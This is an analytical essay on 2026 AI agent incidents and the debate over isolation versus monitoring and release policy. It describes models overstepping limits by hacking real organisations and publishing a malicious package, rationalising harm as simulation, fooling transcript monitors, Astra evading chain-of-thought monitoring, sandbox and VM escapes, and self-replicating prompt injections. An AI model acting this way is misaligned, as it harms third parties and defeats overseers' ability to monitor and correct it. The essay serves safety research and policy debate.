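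OpenAI's low-severity examples are a little more worrying than the label suggests. In one, the model started a second coding session with looser permissions than it needed. In another, it explored other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. In the third, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it could run. Little happened in the last two cases partly because the attempts failed. OpenAI also notes that a replay doesn't always lead the model to the same misbehaviour, and it gives no catch rate.

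After these tests, OpenAI restored limited internal access. By July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards and was adjusting them to interrupt users less often.

### Reasoning that explains away the evidence

Written reasoning can also help a model rationalize unsafe actions. In September, Anthropic concluded that its models had shown "biased reasoning" in the summer's incidents, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. In the clearest case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a real registry while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation.

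Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real. It showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own, and they classified 79 per cent of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded this at only 1 per cent of its actions.

The company then ran a resampling experiment. Researchers cut off the recorded transcript at one of two points, changed the evidence in front of the model and let it continue. At one point Mythos 5 was only exploring, and at the other it was about to commit to publishing the package. In some versions researchers added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine certificate details, and in others they added signs that the systems were fake.

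At the later point, evidence that the target was real increased how often the model wrote that it might be, from about 11 to 88 per cent of replays. But the model went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays whichever evidence it saw. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet made it abandon the original route every time, and in 22 per cent of those replays it still looked for a simulated place to publish the package.

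Mythos 5's stated doubts were a poor guide to what it would do. Its tendency to continue what it had started seems to explain part of this. When researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, the model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If three of its own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40 per cent. This suggests that a harness should repeat important limits just before risky actions instead of relying on an instruction from hours earlier.

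These experiments are limited because the replays start from a transcript that already contains the model's earlier misconduct, which could encourage more of it, and because other language models graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate. It also can't say whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed what it wrote. Tools that translate a model's activations into words detected a "this is real" signal at 44 of the 234 actions where the written reasoning referred to a simulation. But these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

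### Models that stopped and models that carried on

| Model | What its reasoning said about the targets | How the run ended | What changed its behaviour in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Carried on until the session timed out | An explicit statement that the host was real |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | Stopped | Placing a statement that the target was real in its own reasoning |
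| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Carried on until the company's system stopped responding | Notices that it had no permission |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Tried to quit, then carried on until its token budget ran out | Not tested |

The internal research model looks like the success in this group, but it may have been lucky. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If every further ten actions gave it another independent chance at that rate, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time:

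1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

If the model's decisions depend on one another, as the momentum in these transcripts suggests, it might have continued for much longer. Anthropic doesn't know how much they do.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already identified the company as real, so further evidence of that made little difference. It acted against the company in about 69 per cent of unedited replays and 67 per cent of those in which researchers had added a record of the firm's long history. A banner on the site forbidding access cut the rate to about 23 per cent, nearly all of which involved only reading, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Making the models better at recognising real systems might therefore have helped prevent the Mythos 5 incident, but not the Opus 4.7 one.

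### When the reasoning persuades the monitor

Anthropic also ran its safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth. These safeguards included an offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards and normally reads the reasoning, and auto mode, which doesn't see the agent's explanations.

| Incident | Offline monitor, with reasoning | Offline monitor, without reasoning | Auto mode |
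|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | Would have blocked 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% during the attack | No figure given | Would have blocked 55% |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident | Flagged nothing | Would have blocked 7% |

Mythos 5 insisted in its reasoning that everything was simulated, which convinced the monitor too. METR found a similar weakness when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the Hugging Face transcripts. Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. By contrast, the internal research model's reasoning helped the monitor. The model's actions looked like an ordinary exercise, and the monitor caught the incident only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it.

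A developer could run such a monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and raise an alert if either pass finds something. That would have caught Mythos 5 and the internal model. It would also roughly double the computing needed for the review and add false alarms, though three incidents are far too few to estimate how many.

### Recognising a test

Reading a model's reasoning can help developers spot when it behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, and Korbak and colleagues list detecting this among the uses of monitoring. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, so developers can conclude little from the absence of such a remark.

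The summer's incidents add the opposite danger, that a model mistakes the real world for a test and behaves worse. Anthropic studied this by building simulated hacking exercises with no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or planting malicious code, in 82 per cent of runs. Of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. In all the harmful runs, the model had written that the situation was fake in some way. The rates are hard to interpret because the exercises were simulated, so the model was right.

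Since no model did severe harm while treating everything as real, the rate in these tests breaks down into

harm rate = *q* × *h*

where *q* is the share of runs in which the model thinks the situation is at least partly fake, and *h* is the share of those runs in which it then does severe harm. The newer models had lower values of both. A developer can reasonably hope that an improvement in *h* carries over to real use. But in real use *q* is the rate at which a model mistakes reality for a simulation, and a simulated test can't measure that, because there the model's suspicion is correct.

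Training may raise *q*. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that its models tend to assume they are in one when unsure. It found Mythos 5 using this assumption to excuse reckless or dishonest acts in about 0.025 per cent of training episodes, mostly in tasks where a flaw had removed the intended solution. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of those tasks. Mythos 5's final training also left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, which Anthropic considers a mistake. Another version of the model, trained with more of these exercises, showed markedly less biased reasoning.

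## Is isolation the only protection that can be relied on?

Training a model to accept that a task is impossible seems to make it less reckless, but nobody can say how it will behave in a situation that no test resembled. The case for isolation is that developers shouldn't have to know. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Any safeguard that works by influencing or judging a model's behaviour misses some harmful actions.
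2. Capable agents act so often, and can do so much with a single action, that those misses cause serious harm.
3. A limit enforced outside the model holds whatever the model intends.
4. Therefore, developers can rely only on limits of that kind.

It is widely accepted that safeguards miss things, and *Parallax* (2026) gives a reason to think that better ones won't solve the problem. It argues that prompts, output filters and safety training improve a model's judgements without constraining its actions, because they all work through language. It compares them to a security policy that the operating system doesn't enforce, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop a determined attacker. This is a little too strong, since a classifier that blocks a command does constrain the agent, but the constraint is only as good as the classifier's judgement. In August, Willison described a case in which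 auto mode, Claude Code's reviewing classifier, allowed malware to start. After Claude noticed, auto mode blocked the command meant to stop the malware.

The premise about volume is easy to check with the earlier example of a company whose agents take a million actions a day and attempt something harmful once in 10,000. That makes 36,500 attempts a year. To let through only one a year, the safeguards could miss no more than

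1 ÷ 36,500 ≈ 0.003 per cent

of them. Auto mode misses about 17 per cent of overeager actions, a rate more than 6,000 times as high. Not every overeager action is harmful, but no plausible correction closes a gap that size.

The premise about outside limits may mean only that a limit works the same way whether the agent is careless, deceived or hostile. That is true, and it is the main attraction of isolation. The premise may also mean that the limit won't fail, which is false of most real sandboxes. The conclusion depends on something close to this second meaning, because a barrier that fails often is no more reliable than a classifier that fails as often.

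Barriers also tend to fail differently from classifiers. A classifier lets through a small but steady number of harmful actions, which its operator can count. A flaw in a sandbox may go unused for years until one agent finds it and tells the others, and then every agent in a sandbox of the same design can escape. A barrier with a 1 per cent chance of such a failure each year would have about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one. Its record would then look much better than the classifier's, but that would not show that the barrier was safe.

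### Mitchell's version of the argument

Mitchell (2026), in *When the Agent Is the Adversary*, calls architectural containment "the only durable safety strategy". The April paper responds to the disclosure that a frontier model had escaped its sandbox and hidden its changes to a project's history. Mitchell describes how alignment training, sandboxes, software that intercepts tool calls, and logs that the agent can reach each fail if the agent is the adversary. The paper also cites 698 incidents of AI scheming that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience documented between October 2025 and March 2026, with a 4.9-fold acceleration. Wider use of agents and closer attention to them could account for some of that increase.

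Architectural containment turns out to be broader than isolation. Mitchell derives five requirements:

- layers of operating-system privilege, combined with analysis of what the agent means to do
- monitoring that infers intent from sequences of actions
- independent monitoring of whether the containment is still intact
- audit records that the agent cannot perceive
- monitoring for behaviour outside the range expected of the model

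Three of the five requirements are forms of monitoring, and the operating-system requirement includes a judgement about intent. All of these can miss things, so the paper is better evidence for putting enforcement and monitoring outside the model's control than for isolation alone. Mitchell finds no publicly described system that meets all five requirements, so nobody yet knows whether they would be enough. Mitchell also declares patents that address several of them and would presumably benefit if developers adopted the approach, which is a good reason to want independent tests of it.

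Mitchell argues that containment is durable because other developers will inevitably match today's most capable models, including with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Containment has an advantage here because a company can apply it to any model, whoever trained it. But it protects only against models that somebody chooses to contain, and a criminal who downloads a model can run it without a sandbox as easily as they can remove its safety training.

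### The practitioners' diagnosis

Many security practitioners think the incidents of 2026 happened because the companies never built proper barriers, not because barriers can't hold. Willison (2026) quotes Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an open-weight model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped in the same way and hacked into most networks. He thinks people were surprised only because they had assumed that OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. AISI's container tests lend some support to his claim about older models, since a model from late 2025 often found weaknesses that researchers had planted. But OpenAI's agents also used flaws that nobody had known about, and Ptacek offers no test of an older model to support his belief.

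Joshua Saxe, who was the technical lead for AI security at Meta before co-founding a security company, reaches a similar conclusion in ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*. Saxe says better sandboxing and a team watching for misbehaviour, both standard practice, would have been enough to stop the incidents at the models' current level of ability. Saxe blames the omissions on the pace of work, saying that training and evaluation teams worked 60-hour weeks to keep up with rival companies and had a security culture like that of a graduate student laboratory. Green adds that when OpenAI rebuilt the package store its agents had broken into, it did not fix a flaw in the underlying operating system that had been public for weeks.

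The Google case also involved ordinary weaknesses. According to *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, the company's Gemini model got into three real organisations during an evaluation in May 2026. It used a guessed password in one case and publicly exposed credentials in the other two. Each time, Gemini stopped only after it had gained access.

If the practitioners are right, ordinary isolation would have prevented most of the damage. But their diagnosis doesn't favour isolation alone, because Saxe counts monitoring among the basic precautions. Even well-designed isolation may also be unreliable in practice if the people who set it up often make mistakes. Several companies with skilled staff and strong reasons for care left routes to the internet open, in some cases for months.

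### Useful work needs openings

An agent that can reach nothing can do very little, so nearly every practical sandbox has openings. The illustrative snapshot of Codex that Trębacz and colleagues published gives a rough idea of what closing them would cost. Of 10,000 actions, 720 involved a request to leave the sandbox. Refusing all of them would block only about 7 per cent of actions, but most tasks take many actions. If each had an independent 7.2 per cent chance of needing something outside, the share of 20-action tasks that ran into the boundary at least once would be

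1 − (1 − 0.072)²⁰ ≈ 78 per cent

The true share is probably lower, because such requests cluster in certain tasks and an agent can sometimes find another way. Even so, blocking a small share of actions could spoil much of the work.

Developers have generally chosen to leave openings in isolation, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Training gives them another reason to do so. Saxe points out that developers want models to practise on realistic tasks lasting days, with thousands of copies working in parallel, and that real programmers download packages. OpenAI's agents had access to the package store for that reason, and they used it to escape their isolated environment.

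Attackers can also exploit a sandbox's openings without the agent escaping. TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* (2026) reports that the security firm Lasso found attackers could use prompt injection to manipulate the autonomous agent OpenClaw inside NemoClaw, Nvidia's sandboxed environment for it. The article concludes that a sandbox alone can't prevent an agent from being manipulated into leaking data or rewriting its own instructions.

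Defenders of isolation can answer that developers should choose each opening in advance and make it as narrow as possible. The mathematical guarantee in *Containment Verification* also depends on developers doing this. CoSAI would limit each action as well as each address. A rule would specify on whose behalf the agent acts, what it may do, to which resource and under what conditions. An agent that delegates work to another could not pass on more authority than it has.

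This answer works well for repetitive jobs. A gym's booking agent only needs to change one member's reservations, and somebody can write a rule that allows just that. The answer works much less well for a coding agent whose user can't predict what the next bug will require. Either the rules are broad and the guarantee is weak, or somebody keeps adding exceptions and the protection depends on that person's judgement.

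Keeping a model from its users altogether also has drawbacks. The US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because of their hacking ability. Saxe thinks a faster release would have done more good than harm. Defenders had used AI to fix tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, while attackers were mostly relying on deception and flaws that were already public. That balance could change, and Saxe complains that no friendly government that he knows of is tracking it.

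### Agents that reach one another

A sandbox normally separates an agent from its host, but it may not separate the agent from other agents that use the same service, as the message board in OpenAI's package store showed. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* therefore argues that containment must cover the whole network around an agent. Agents in ordinary use can persuade or exploit one another, and the paper says the available defences are too immature for confident deployment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes more generally that safety properties often do not carry over from single agents to groups.

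An attacker could exploit these connections. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes how an email assistant that reads a malicious message could forward it to every contact, whose own assistants might do the same. Green notes that OpenAI's alignment group has released evidence that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections of this kind. If such models also share a service they can write to, an attack could spread among them even if every agent's sandbox holds, because the instructions travel through messages that the agents are allowed to send.

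A simple model from the study of epidemics shows what such an attack would need. Let *k* be the number of other agents that read what an affected agent writes, and *p* the chance that each of them obeys and passes the instructions on. Each affected agent then affects, on average,

*R* = *k* × *p*

others. The attack grows if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below. Suppose *p* is 0.1 per cent, roughly the rate at which single injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in the Gray Swan benchmark. Each affected agent would have to reach more than 1,000 others. At 5 per cent, just over 20 would be enough. Safeguards lower *p*, while isolation lowers *k* only if it restricts what agents can send to one another. Either could keep *R* below 1, and the two multiply.

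According to Green, nobody had seen a self-replicating injection in the wild by the end of September. Lemmer-Webber (2026) had predicted one in March, in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, after an attacker tampered with a software package so that it installed OpenClaw on about 4,000 users' machines.

Agents can also influence one another to misbehave without an attacker. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the agents behind the Hugging Face attack began calling themselves a "swarm" and cited their peers in their reasoning as grounds to continue. This is evidence of influence rather than escape, but it suggests that tests of single agents may not show how a group will behave.

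In a test environment, the remedy is more isolation. A developer can give each agent its own copy of every service and erase it afterwards, though this requires more machines and slows the work. Isolation is harder in ordinary use, because people often deploy agents to exchange emails and documents with others. A developer can limit how many messages an agent sends, which lowers *k*, but something must still judge the content of the remaining messages.

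### An authorised user with a harmful purpose

A sandbox doesn't stop an authorised user from asking for dangerous information and acting on the answer, and a mathematically checked layer doesn't check whether the answer is dangerous.

Deployment safeguards can be unreliable here too. The Cooperative AI Foundation mentions a hacking group that got past them by splitting a campaign among several agents, presumably so that no agent's part looked harmful enough to refuse. But isolation does not replace these safeguards. Relying on isolation alone would mean denying everyone access to the model, because a rule that refuses access to particular users is itself a deployment safeguard. Isolation may be the most reliable protection against what an agent does by itself, but it cannot be the only protection a public service needs.

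### A barrier is also software

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), which reports the test behind the finding that Schneier relayed, provides the clearest evidence that barriers have flaws of their own. A researcher at Trail of Bits, a security firm, asked GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from the kind of virtual machine the researcher normally used as a sandbox, and counted three escapes. After each of the first two, the researcher updated or rebuilt the machine's software to make escape harder. The model first used a publicly known flaw, then flaws that the machine's software supplier had not yet fixed, and finally a combination that included several previously unknown flaws. The last effort took roughly 12 hours, with little human help.

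The setup favoured the model in some ways. The researcher started the agent on the host, outside the virtual machine it was supposed to escape, which probably made the host easier to study. The first "escape" crashed the host before the model got out, although the researcher was certain that a revised version would have worked. The researcher also restarted the machine whenever it froze, whereas a real operator might have investigated. An ordinary virtual machine is still not an adequate barrier against such a model, because several of the flaws were real and new.

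The same model did not escape from Firecracker, the small, security-focused virtual machine, but it did crash the host machine through flaws in the Linux kernel. Trail of Bits calls Firecracker a much harder target and thinks the model might have succeeded with more time. It recommends using barriers with little code to attack, updating them quickly, limiting how long an agent can run, and giving it a fresh environment each time. It also recommends active monitoring, which is a deployment safeguard rather than a barrier.

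The best reply to this objection is that software flaws are finite, at least in a small program that changes slowly. The researcher reported the newly found flaws, and developers have fixed some of them. If defenders use capable models to search their own barriers before anyone else does, those barriers could get stronger as models improve. This is most plausible for a program as small as Firecracker or a mathematically checked layer, and much less plausible for a whole operating system that gets new code every week. An air gap avoids relying on most of this software, though Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that ingenuity or a little human help can sometimes get past even that.

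### What an isolated model can't reveal

Suppose a model completes 10,000 tasks in a sealed sandbox without doing anything harmful. By a standard statistical rule, if an event never happens in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Here that means less than 0.03 per cent, or about one task in 3,300. If the company then lets the model do a million tasks, up to 300 could go wrong without contradicting the test.

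The larger problem is that the bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. A model in a sealed sandbox never holds a customer's password or receives email from strangers, so the test can't show how it would handle either. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests missed some behaviours of its long-running model, which the company discovered only when staff began using it for real work. Likewise, Google knows that Gemini stopped after getting into real organisations, but it knows this only because the isolation had failed.

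Simulated services can fill part of the gap, but models often suspect they are in a simulation, which can change what they do. Developers can also relax the isolation gradually, for example by letting the model read real data before it can change any, then letting it make changes that are easy to undo, and watching closely at each step. This is sensible, but it means relying on monitors when developers know least about the model. Someone who trusted only isolation could avoid that by keeping the model isolated permanently, but would again give up most of its usefulness.

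### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

Despite the five objections, isolation remains the strongest protection against one kind of harm, though its drawbacks grow as the agent becomes more useful. Few people in the 2026 debate argued that it was sufficient. The open question was where to focus further work, and Kapoor and Narayanan gave the most developed answer in September.

They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they disagree that companies only need to apply 30-year-old security methods to a new kind of program. They call the security of AI agents "AI control", which includes monitoring as well as isolation. They believe it will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough. They want research into better methods, tools that make existing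 research usable, and changes within companies so that staff use those tools.

They also argue that additional effort on control is likely to achieve more than additional effort on alignment, meaning giving models the right aims. Under the simple risk formula, which multiplies attempts, misses and damage, this claim depends on cost. Halving any of the three halves the risk, so the next dollar is best spent where a halving costs least. Companies had left known control techniques unused, so the first improvements in control should be cheap.

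That is a good argument, but it favours control less than it seems to. Saxe describes the same backlog of unused research in alignment as in monitoring and sandboxing. Better training also probably explains some of the large drop in misaligned use on Anthropic's Siren test. If easy gains remain in both areas, the case for favouring control depends on whether the gains from control will last.

Kapoor and Narayanan also now think they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing models, as opposed to deploying them widely. They remain cautiously optimistic, partly because of what they call the continuity hypothesis. Rogue agents came to public attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, which gave society time to react.

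The record includes only the incidents that people discovered, which weakens this reason. Agents that hid their traces well would not appear in it, so we can't conclude that all cases were clumsy because the known ones were. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its fourth incident, although the transcripts were in its own records.

### Barriers against a model that wants out

Many alignment researchers doubt that control can keep up with more capable models. As Kapoor and Narayanan summarise this view, agents will learn to reason covertly as they improve, and incidents will become more common and more damaging. A barrier would then only delay a model that tries to escape and is good enough at finding flaws or persuading people. On this argument, developers should use the delay to build models that wouldn't try to escape. It comes from the AI-box debate but no longer depends on superintelligence,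 because Trail of Bits has already seen an ordinary virtual machine fail to contain a commercial model within hours.

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* disagrees with the economist Tyler Cowen for taking comfort in how little harm the attack did. Before July, the post argues, people could reasonably doubt that an AI would hack a company on its own. Now that one has, they should estimate the danger from what they already know about hacking and from the steady improvement in models, not from one mild case. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether a smarter version would have tried to cover its tracks. One of the outside investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

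These arguments are good reasons not to be reassured by the mild outcome, but they are weaker evidence that every barrier will fail. A hurricane strengthens towards its centre for known physical reasons, whereas the damage from an escaped agent depends partly on defences that people can improve between incidents. Sourbut distinguishes break-ins and break-outs, which have happened, from full escape and infiltrating an organisation from within, which remain hypothetical. Evidence that models can break in or break out is only indirect evidence about these hypothetical cases.

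The alignment view faces the same problem that led to the argument for isolation. If developers can't verify that a model has the right aims, having tried to instil those aims doesn't make it safe to remove the barriers. The view is a reason to work on alignment as well as isolation, and perhaps to slow down, but not to weaken the sandbox in the meantime.

### How fast, and at what price?

Part of this dispute is about how quickly models outgrow barriers, and evidence can settle much of it. So far, the answer depends on the barrier. Models caught up with AISI's hardest container tasks within months, and a standard virtual machine has now failed too, but Firecracker held in Trail of Bits' one attempt. Repeating that attack with each new model, using fixed time limits and a fully updated Firecracker, would show whether fixing flaws keeps pace with finding them. Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism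 looks justified if it does, but the alignment researchers have the better forecast if small barriers begin to fall as quickly as containers did. Saxe thinks known precautions were enough for the models of mid-2026 but expects they won't be in a year.

People who agreed on every one of those numbers could still disagree about how much usefulness to give up. If *p* is the chance that an opening leads to a disaster, *D* the damage and *U* the value of the work that the opening makes possible, then closing it is worthwhile when

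*p* × *D* > *U*

Two companies with the same *p* might decide differently because one runs a hospital and the other makes games. They might also disagree about whether to treat a very small chance of an enormous loss like any other expected loss, and multiplying *p* by the size of the loss does not settle that question.

Much of the damage, *D*, may also fall on someone other than the AI company. OpenAI gained from realistic tests, while Hugging Face had its systems broken into. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, which would make a company count more of the damage when it decides what to leave open. Saxe expects commercial pressure to reduce some of the risk, since no customer wants a coding agent that hacks another company 0.1 per cent of the time, but thinks the remaining risk will probably require regulation.

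## How do developers decide who gets a model and what it may touch?

For now, AI companies mostly decide for themselves who may use a model and which protections come with it. The table lists five levels of release they can choose from, from the narrowest to the widest.

| Level | Example | Who controls the isolation | Safeguards in force | Who can remove the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack | The developer | Whatever the developer applies, which in tests may be very little | The developer's staff |
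| Selected partners | Claude Mythos Preview | The partner | Choice of partners, security requirements | The developer |
| Vetted professionals | Claude Mythos 5.2, GPT-5.6-Cyber | The customer | Identity checks, banned uses, monitoring, with fewer classifiers or refusals | The developer |
| General release | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra | The developer in hosted products, the user on their own machine | Training, classifiers, monitoring, permission checks | The developer, though users can turn off permission prompts |
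| Public weights | Any open-weight model | Whoever runs the model | Training, plus anything the operator adds | Whoever runs the model |

At the first four levels, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company it works with, so the developer can still tighten the safeguards or cut off access. The developer gives up control of the isolation much earlier than control of the weights, because a partner that runs an agent on its own code usually builds the sandbox, chooses the tools and holds the credentials.

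### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview could cause too much damage for general release, but it did not withhold the model from everyone. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers could have used this ability against much of the world's software, but the software's owners could use it to fix the flaws first.

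In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave model access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code for flaws and simulating attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

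In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

This policy lets a private company decide who gets the tools to defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises this concern about both developers. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, while about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview. However, the first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. More people searching would not have removed the bottleneck, which Anthropic reported was now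 checking and patching those flaws.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

The two statements can be reconciled. Anthropic had said it was hard to make safeguards both strong and precise, and it released Fable 5 by giving up much of the precision. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers sent most biology and chemistry requests, along with requests they flagged as related to cybersecurity, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Glasswing partners could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

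Fable 5 is therefore the clearest example of a developer acting on the claim that safeguards can make a dangerous model safe enough. In June, Anthropic put on general sale a capability it had considered too dangerous to sell in April. Defenders had gained two months to fix flaws, but the main change was the safeguards.

The evidence that those safeguards would hold was mixed from the start. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any request, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Within weeks, a jailbreak led the US government to restrict exports of both models. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, the order covered all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, and the company responded by blocking access for everyone. The testing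 had missed something important, but because Anthropic still held the weights, it could withdraw the model and bring it back with a new classifier.

Anthropic still offers one version of its model to vetted organisations and another to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current version for vetted organisations, which shares its underlying model with the public Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, and security teams have been able to apply for one of them since October.

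| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
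| Outbound network controls and background checks | Not required | Required | Required |

Under the tiers, an organisation that wants fewer safeguards for offensive work must provide more isolation by controlling outgoing connections. But applicants attest to these controls, so Anthropic relies partly on their word. It keeps records of prompts and outputs for most members, and can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation. All tiers ban activities such as extortion and the mass destruction of data.

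When deciding on membership, Anthropic considers an organisation's competence and whether someone could compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Developers can also share a powerful model but limit what people can ask of it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could use the model through a product that scans their code for flaws and suggests patches. These customers benefit from the model but cannot give it arbitrary tasks.

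### OpenAI's vetted access

In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was focusing less on restricting what models could do and more on verifying who used their most sensitive abilities. It planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, far more than the roughly 50 organisations that then had Mythos Preview.

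OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers that followed in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to be better at some hacking tasks and to refuse less often. OpenAI measured how often the model in each tier would carry out advanced requests, such as getting around a login system.

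| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference to these requests, because the model still refused nearly all of them. OpenAI had to train a different model to lift those refusals. But in a separate test with jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59 per cent of requests, so a user who knows how to disguise a request can get past its training quite often. The classifiers are the next safeguard against such requests, and Blue removes them.

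OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and requires legal attestations. Since September 1 it has required individual members to sign in with hardware security keys, which make accounts harder to steal. It advises members to run the models in a sandbox away from the open internet and from sensitive live systems, and strongly encourages them to turn on auto-review.

Anthropic is stricter than OpenAI at the most permissive levels. It admits individuals only to its lowest tier and requires network controls for the other two. OpenAI accepts individuals for both Blue and Red, and recommends a sandbox but doesn't require one. The difference matters because Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of an ordinary virtual machine.

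### Releasing a model rated Critical

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has Critical cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that Astra was the first model to reach this level. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

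OpenAI had suspected the rating since early August and delayed parts of Astra's development and release, so the release was less abrupt than those dates suggest. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), businesses got Astra first so they could fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI initially reserved the most advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers. Like Anthropic, it eventually offered one model with different safeguards for different users.

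OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rested on both training and monitoring. In the jailbreak test, Astra let through 8.5 per cent of requests, down from 41 per cent. In tests built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards targeted the surrounding infrastructure 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. For all external use of Astra with tools, OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and can stop its actions.

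OpenAI disclosed a weakness in that monitor at launch. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks. OpenAI has little sign that Astra does this unprompted, but the result means that the case for release depends more on the model's training than on the monitor meant to back it up.

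### Why internal use counts as deployment

The incidents of summer 2026 showed that a model can affect the outside world before customers have it. The prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face had no customers, and OpenAI never meant it to have any. A model begins to affect the world when a harness connects it to tools, whether a customer, an employee or an automated test starts it.

Internal agents can also be more dangerous than released ones. They may be more capable, they often run without classifiers, and they run close to the systems that hold the developer's own code, credentials and weights. Employees give these agents broad access to make them more useful.

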